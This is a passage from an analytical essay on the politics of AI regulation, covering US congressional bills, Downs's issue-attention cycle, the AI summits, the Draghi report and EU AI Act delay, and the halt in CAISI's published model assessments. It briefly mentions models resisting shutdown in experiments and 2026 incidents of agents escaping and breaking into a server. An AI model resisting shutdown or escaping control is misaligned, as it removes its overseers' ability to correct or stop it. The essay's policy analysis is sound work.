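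Congress also treats the electricity costs of AI differently from its loss-of-control risks. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. By then, none of the four proposals on frontier AI had come to a vote. Senators may have backed the bill for its permitting rules, but the difference suggests that electricity costs are much easier to legislate on than loss-of-control risks.

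Sanders tried to connect the two subjects before the election. In March he introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would halt data centre construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The bill gives people who dislike data centres a reason to support AI safety legislation. It also makes their support ambiguous, because they might lose interest once their utility bills stopped rising.

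Polls offer more direct evidence about AI itself. In September, 64 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. According to Wiblin, four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans. These answers suggest that a Republican legislator could back some kind of safety rule without a voter backlash. They are weak evidence of how voters would react to a licence, a pause or a ban, because each has drawbacks that the questions did not mention.

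### Where a bill can still fail

Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors must start again in January. A new bill first goes to one or more committees, whose chairs decide whether to hold a vote. Republican chairs have let the House bills wait, but Democrats will now run the committees. Party leaders also decide which bills reach the floor. In September, Democrat Don Beyer told the Associated Press that enough members already supported both a frontier safety bill and a kill switch, and that it was "very much a leadership issue". His claim should be easier to check once Democrats control the schedule.

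No single committee is responsible for AI, which affects jobs, defence, trade and consumer protection. Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI in the Senate, and Van Hollen wants a joint committee of both houses. Such a committee could write one coherent bill, as Baird's proposed commission would, but the new committee would take work from lawmakers who already handle AI. Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a select panel, and Cruz said that removing AI from his committee "makes no sense".

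In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a bill by prolonging debate so that it never comes to a vote. Ending a filibuster takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. If Congress passes the bill and the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote in favour.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
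|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators looks possible, since Hawley, Kennedy and Blackburn have all been active on AI. Finding 11, along with 31 Republicans in the House, would be much harder while Trump opposes regulation. He told The New York Times after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," but added that he was open to good ideas.

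Wiblin describes ways around the veto. Congress could attach popular measures, such as better funding for the testing centre, to laws the government cannot easily do without, like the annual defence bill. The Senate could question nominees about AI before confirming them, and committees could make company staff testify under oath. The defence bill is a promising option, although Trump has vetoed one before. In November 2026 legislators were already trying to add limits on AI chip sales to China to it, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Those limits would affect who can train frontier models but would not make any American model safer.

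By 4 December Democrats had still not agreed on a plan. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading ideas as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some members also wanted a kill switch. That week Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be considered a national emergency. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, with Moran as one of its leaders.

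Members also had not agreed on whether a federal law should override state rules, the question Beall had answered in June 2025. Preemption could attract Republicans who dislike many different state laws, but it could lose the votes of Democrats who do not want to weaken California's. Trahan's compromise would leave stricter state laws in force, which protects California's but gives companies less of the uniformity they want. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November and will be a member when the House takes up the question.

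## How attention fades and how reports can favour less regulation

Public interest in AI safety may fade before Congress agrees on a bill, as it has in the past. Alarm about AI in 2023 led to an international summit and to government testing institutes in Britain and the United States, but within two years governments were talking mostly about investment.

### Downs's cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public interest in most domestic problems rises and falls without much regard to whether the problem itself is getting worse. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

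1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. **Alarmed discovery.** Dramatic events frighten the public, which also feels confident that somebody can solve the problem soon.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Decline.** People become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue is entering its second stage.
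5. **Post-problem.** Interest is low and revives only now and then, but the agencies and programmes that governments created in the meantime usually survive.

Downs expected a problem to go through the cycle if it hurts only a minority, if its cause benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and if it isn't exciting in itself. AI now meets the first two conditions, since few people have been harmed by an escaped agent and a great many use chatbots. Escaped agents are exciting, but perhaps only while the incidents continue. Downs noted that interest in the causes of the 1960s American city riots dropped sharply once television stopped showing riots every night.

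Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then fell, but not to its old level. In five areas it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it.

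That figure slightly overstates the support for the theory. Peters and Hogwood's list of five leaves out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and was about as active afterwards as before. It also includes education, whose busiest decade in their table was the last one they studied. Their explanation is more useful than the average: a problem that already has an agency no longer faces the doubts a new one does about whether it is the government's business at all.

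### Quiet issues and unacceptable ones

When people pay less attention to an issue, raising it does not necessarily become riskier for a politician. In a review of research on Downs's theory, Gupta (2015) also distinguishes between paying attention to an issue and having an opinion about it.

Environmental protection in the United States is the standard example of public support outlasting attention. According to Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, Americans largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked about the biggest problems, but their support for environmental protection persisted. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion on the environment* reports that concern spread to every social group even as most people's attention moved elsewhere. A senator could presumably still propose a clean water bill safely, though fewer people would notice. Support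 can also fall while people are still paying attention to an issue. Britain's net-zero target lost its cross-party support because prominent politicians attacked it.

When few politicians mention an issue, it may be politically unacceptable or it may only have lost attention. The difference shows in whether politicians who raise it suffer for doing so. In 2025, when interest in AI safety was lower than in 2023 or 2026, members of both parties discussed superintelligence at a House hearing, ControlAI collected most of its British signatures, and California passed SB 53. None of the politicians involved seems to have suffered for it, which is fairly good evidence that AI safety was getting less attention in those places but was still safe to raise.

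### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Even the official names in the series of summits that began at Bletchley show a change in what governments most wanted to discuss.

| Summit | Official name | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Declaration warning of catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks; governments agree to link their safety institutes |
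| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the US and UK do not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits, which the US and China both sign |

At the Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

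The Paris statement still praised the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety, so the governments that signed it had made safety a lower priority without rejecting it. Britain's reasons for not signing were quite different from Vance's. Its government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

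Fading interest is only part of the explanation. The host of a summit sets its agenda, and France was courting investors. The number of countries roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and many of the newcomers cared more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it. The United States also had a new president. Vance's speech is better evidence of what the new administration believed than of a change in what American politicians in general could safely say, but it probably made disagreement riskier for Republicans working in the administration.

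### New names and a missing bill

Downs expected organisations created in response to alarm to outlive it. The British and American institutes have both survived, but they dropped the word "safety" from their names.

Days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Despite its new name, the institute continued to support research on loss of control, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. When AI alarmed the British government again in 2026, Burnham cited the institute's letter.

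In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed his department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press. The first change suggests that "safety" had become an awkward word in Washington, but the centre kept evaluating frontier models under all three names.

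Britain's promised AI law fared worse than its institute. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek a law regulating developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. It later reported that they wanted a broader bill, which would take longer. No bill had appeared by the end of November 2026. Labour MPs kept asking for the bill, so it was probably still acceptable to British voters, but the government seems to have been more worried about the US government's view.

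### The Draghi report

An expert report can make it safer to support weaker rules in the same way that it can make it safer to support stricter ones. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, to report on Europe's competitiveness. She announced this in the speech in which she repeated the warning about extinction.

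Draghi's report came out in September 2024, a month after the EU's AI Act entered into force. He called the Act's ambitions commendable, but wrote that its complexity and its overlaps with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, could hold back European companies. He also criticised the extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing, a threshold that some leading models had already passed. He recommended simpler rules, fewer overlaps and a review of the main AI laws about every three years, but not a pause. He was blunter at the press conference, where he said "We are killing our small businesses," according to Table.Media's *Draghi on EU digital policy* (2024).

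The Draghi report had several of the qualities that Tama, and Cash and colleagues, associate with influence. Draghi had stature and held no office, and the president of the European Commission had asked him for the report. The public affairs consultancy Grayling says in its *Draghi Report* that the European Parliament's main centre-right, liberal and centre-left groups all praised Draghi's message, while environmental organisations objected. Social Democrats who wanted lighter digital rules could now cite a report that their own group had welcomed.

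*The future of European competitiveness*, Mario Draghi's report for the European Commission, says that many of its recommendations appear in von der Leyen's political guidelines and in her instructions to her commissioners. But she published the guidelines in July 2024, two months before the report, so either she had seen drafts or she was already moving in the same direction. In January 2025, the Commission based its five-year economic plan, the Competitiveness Compass, on Draghi's analysis.

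None of this yet meant delaying the AI Act. *AI continent action plan calls for simplification of EU data rules*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes the Commission's promise in its next plan to make the Act "workable" with templates and guidelines. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

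On 16 September 2025, Draghi said the next stage of the AI Act, which covered high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, "should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks" (Markeviciute, 2025, *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*). He had little complaint about the Act's first bans, and he thought the Commission's guidance had clarified what developers had to do. On 19 November, the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act and other digital laws.

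The part of the EU's Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), those duties now start on 2 December 2027 or, for some systems, on 2 August 2028. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. European legislators were evidently able to support delaying rules for one kind of AI while prohibiting another.

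### Why the EU delayed the rules

At least three causes besides Draghi's speech contributed to the Commission's change of position on a pause, although the timing makes the speech look decisive. The Commission ruled out a pause in July, Draghi called for one in September, and the Commission proposed one in November. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter who covers EU technology law, wrote on the day of the speech that it added weight to talks on delay that were already going on.

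**Late standards** best explain which rules the EU delayed. Companies can show that a high-risk system complies with the Act by following technical standards, which Europe's standards bodies had not finished writing. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than the two dates now in the law. This explanation does not fully rule out industry influence, because company employees do much of the work on the committees that write the standards.

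Lobbying by companies explains why there was an organised demand for a delay, but not which duties the Omnibus delayed. The companies' letter asked for a pause in the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Omnibus left the main duties for general-purpose models in place, so the companies got about half of what they wanted. Draghi's report doesn't explain this choice either, because its most specific complaint about the Act concerned general-purpose models.

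American pressure was less directly aimed at the AI Act. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies, but he was mainly objecting to taxes and the regulation of online platforms. Vice President Vance's speech in Paris addressed AI regulation more directly, but a European commissioner would have struggled to justify delaying a law to voters by citing his objections.

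The missing standards would likely have forced some delay even without the Draghi report. The report was probably most useful because Draghi's name allowed politicians to present the delay as a plan for European growth instead of a concession to Washington or to large companies. Brian Mulroney also used the Macdonald report in this way, as support from a respected figure for a change his government had already begun. CADE's *EU AI Act faces complexity test* describes a study that found similar overlaps between the AI Act and other digital laws, so Draghi's diagnosis did not depend on his reputation alone.

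Rules can be simplified without being weakened. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* argues for clear responsibilities and consistent procedures, and says that this does not mean deregulation. But postponing the high-risk duties does little to clarify them. It mainly gives companies and officials more time, and gives legislators another chance to weaken the duties before they apply.

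### How opponents resist

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States had no report as prestigious as Draghi's and have used other means, such as disputing the evidence. For example, they have argued that when a model resists shutdown in an experiment, the result reflects the researchers' artificial scenario more than how the model would behave in real use.

Another way to argue for less regulation is to question the motives of the people who warn about AI. In Paris, Vance said that when a large incumbent company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it. The accusation works better against company executives, who do have something to gain, than against academics or an employee like Coxon who gave up his shares.

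Campaign spending directly increases the political risk of supporting a policy. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI and was running for Congress.

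The model for this approach was a cryptocurrency fund that spent around $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, with advertisements that were mostly about subjects other than cryptocurrency. Such a campaign can narrow the Overton window without changing public opinion about AI if it makes other legislators wonder whether they will be targeted next. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

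Opponents have also tried to override state laws. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the moratorium on state AI rules, Trump signed an order in December that set up a Justice Department team to challenge such rules in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new laws. Preemption is also politically convenient, because a legislator can say she favours one national standard without ever voting for one. If preemption succeeds, it will also remove working examples such as SB 53, which has not ruined the industry and is therefore evidence against the claim that safety rules would.

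### The case for fewer rules

Opponents of regulation also have arguments whose merits do not depend on who pays for the advertisements, and the first concerns innovation. Draghi argues in his report that only large companies, many of them from outside the EU, can afford to comply with complicated rules, so regulation protects the firms it is meant to restrain. In his 2025 speech, he said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20 per cent compared with American ones.

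Much of this evidence is about other laws. *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, points out that 30 per cent of Europe's most valuable start-ups moved to the United States. It dates the moves to 2008–2011, although Draghi's figures run to 2021. Either way, they left before the AI Act existed. The argument is also weaker against a frontier AI law like SB 53, which applies fully only to very large companies.

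The argument about China gained force in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning. The weight it deserves depends on how long a rule would delay a company. A two-week test would reduce an American developer's lead only slightly, while a pause of several years could erase it. The argument is therefore strong against a ban that only one country adopts, but much weaker against audits or incident reports.

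The third argument is that nobody knows enough to write good rules. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They add that restricting powerful models to a few companies could make society more fragile. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to treat loss of control as hypothetical, though an agent that breaks into a server is much less serious than one that nobody can ever stop.

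Kapoor also told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older methods checked whether the agent had booked the right flight, not what it did along the way. A legislator could reasonably conclude that the government should measure first and regulate later, but that order only makes sense if somebody is measuring and publishing the results.

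### The halt in publication at the US testing centre

In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited in the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. The White House had also told it to take down an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

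The officials seem to have thought the models could do harm. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued that security should count for more in evaluating models, and Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed the administration because it could carry out cyberattacks. There is a real case for secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. OpenAI nevertheless argued for preserving the centre's role, and Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation. So this was partly a dispute within the government about who should do the testing.

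CAISI was already weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days in April, and that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision to restrict Mythos. Companies' safety documents for new models that summer listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, a smaller gap than the Associated Press gives.

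Some public testing continues. In July CAISI's parent agency launched a platform that uses unpublished data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). But the platform measures performance rather than safety, and the wider trend is towards secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that in August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it.

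The halt weakens several of the ways a policy becomes acceptable. A published assessment gives journalists a reason to write about AI when there has been no accident, and inquiries can cite its findings. It also protects politicians, particularly Republicans, because they can quote Trump's own officials instead of a campaign group or an AI company.

Without those assessments, the public depends more on the companies' accounts of their own models and on private evaluators, whose access the companies can limit. The halt did attract some attention, as Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Under a November arrangement, the centre's officials informally report to the White House. This could bring the centre more money and influence, but it also gives opponents a new reason to doubt what it publishes next. For now, members of Congress who want to cite a government's published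 findings on the safety of an American model will often have to use Britain's.
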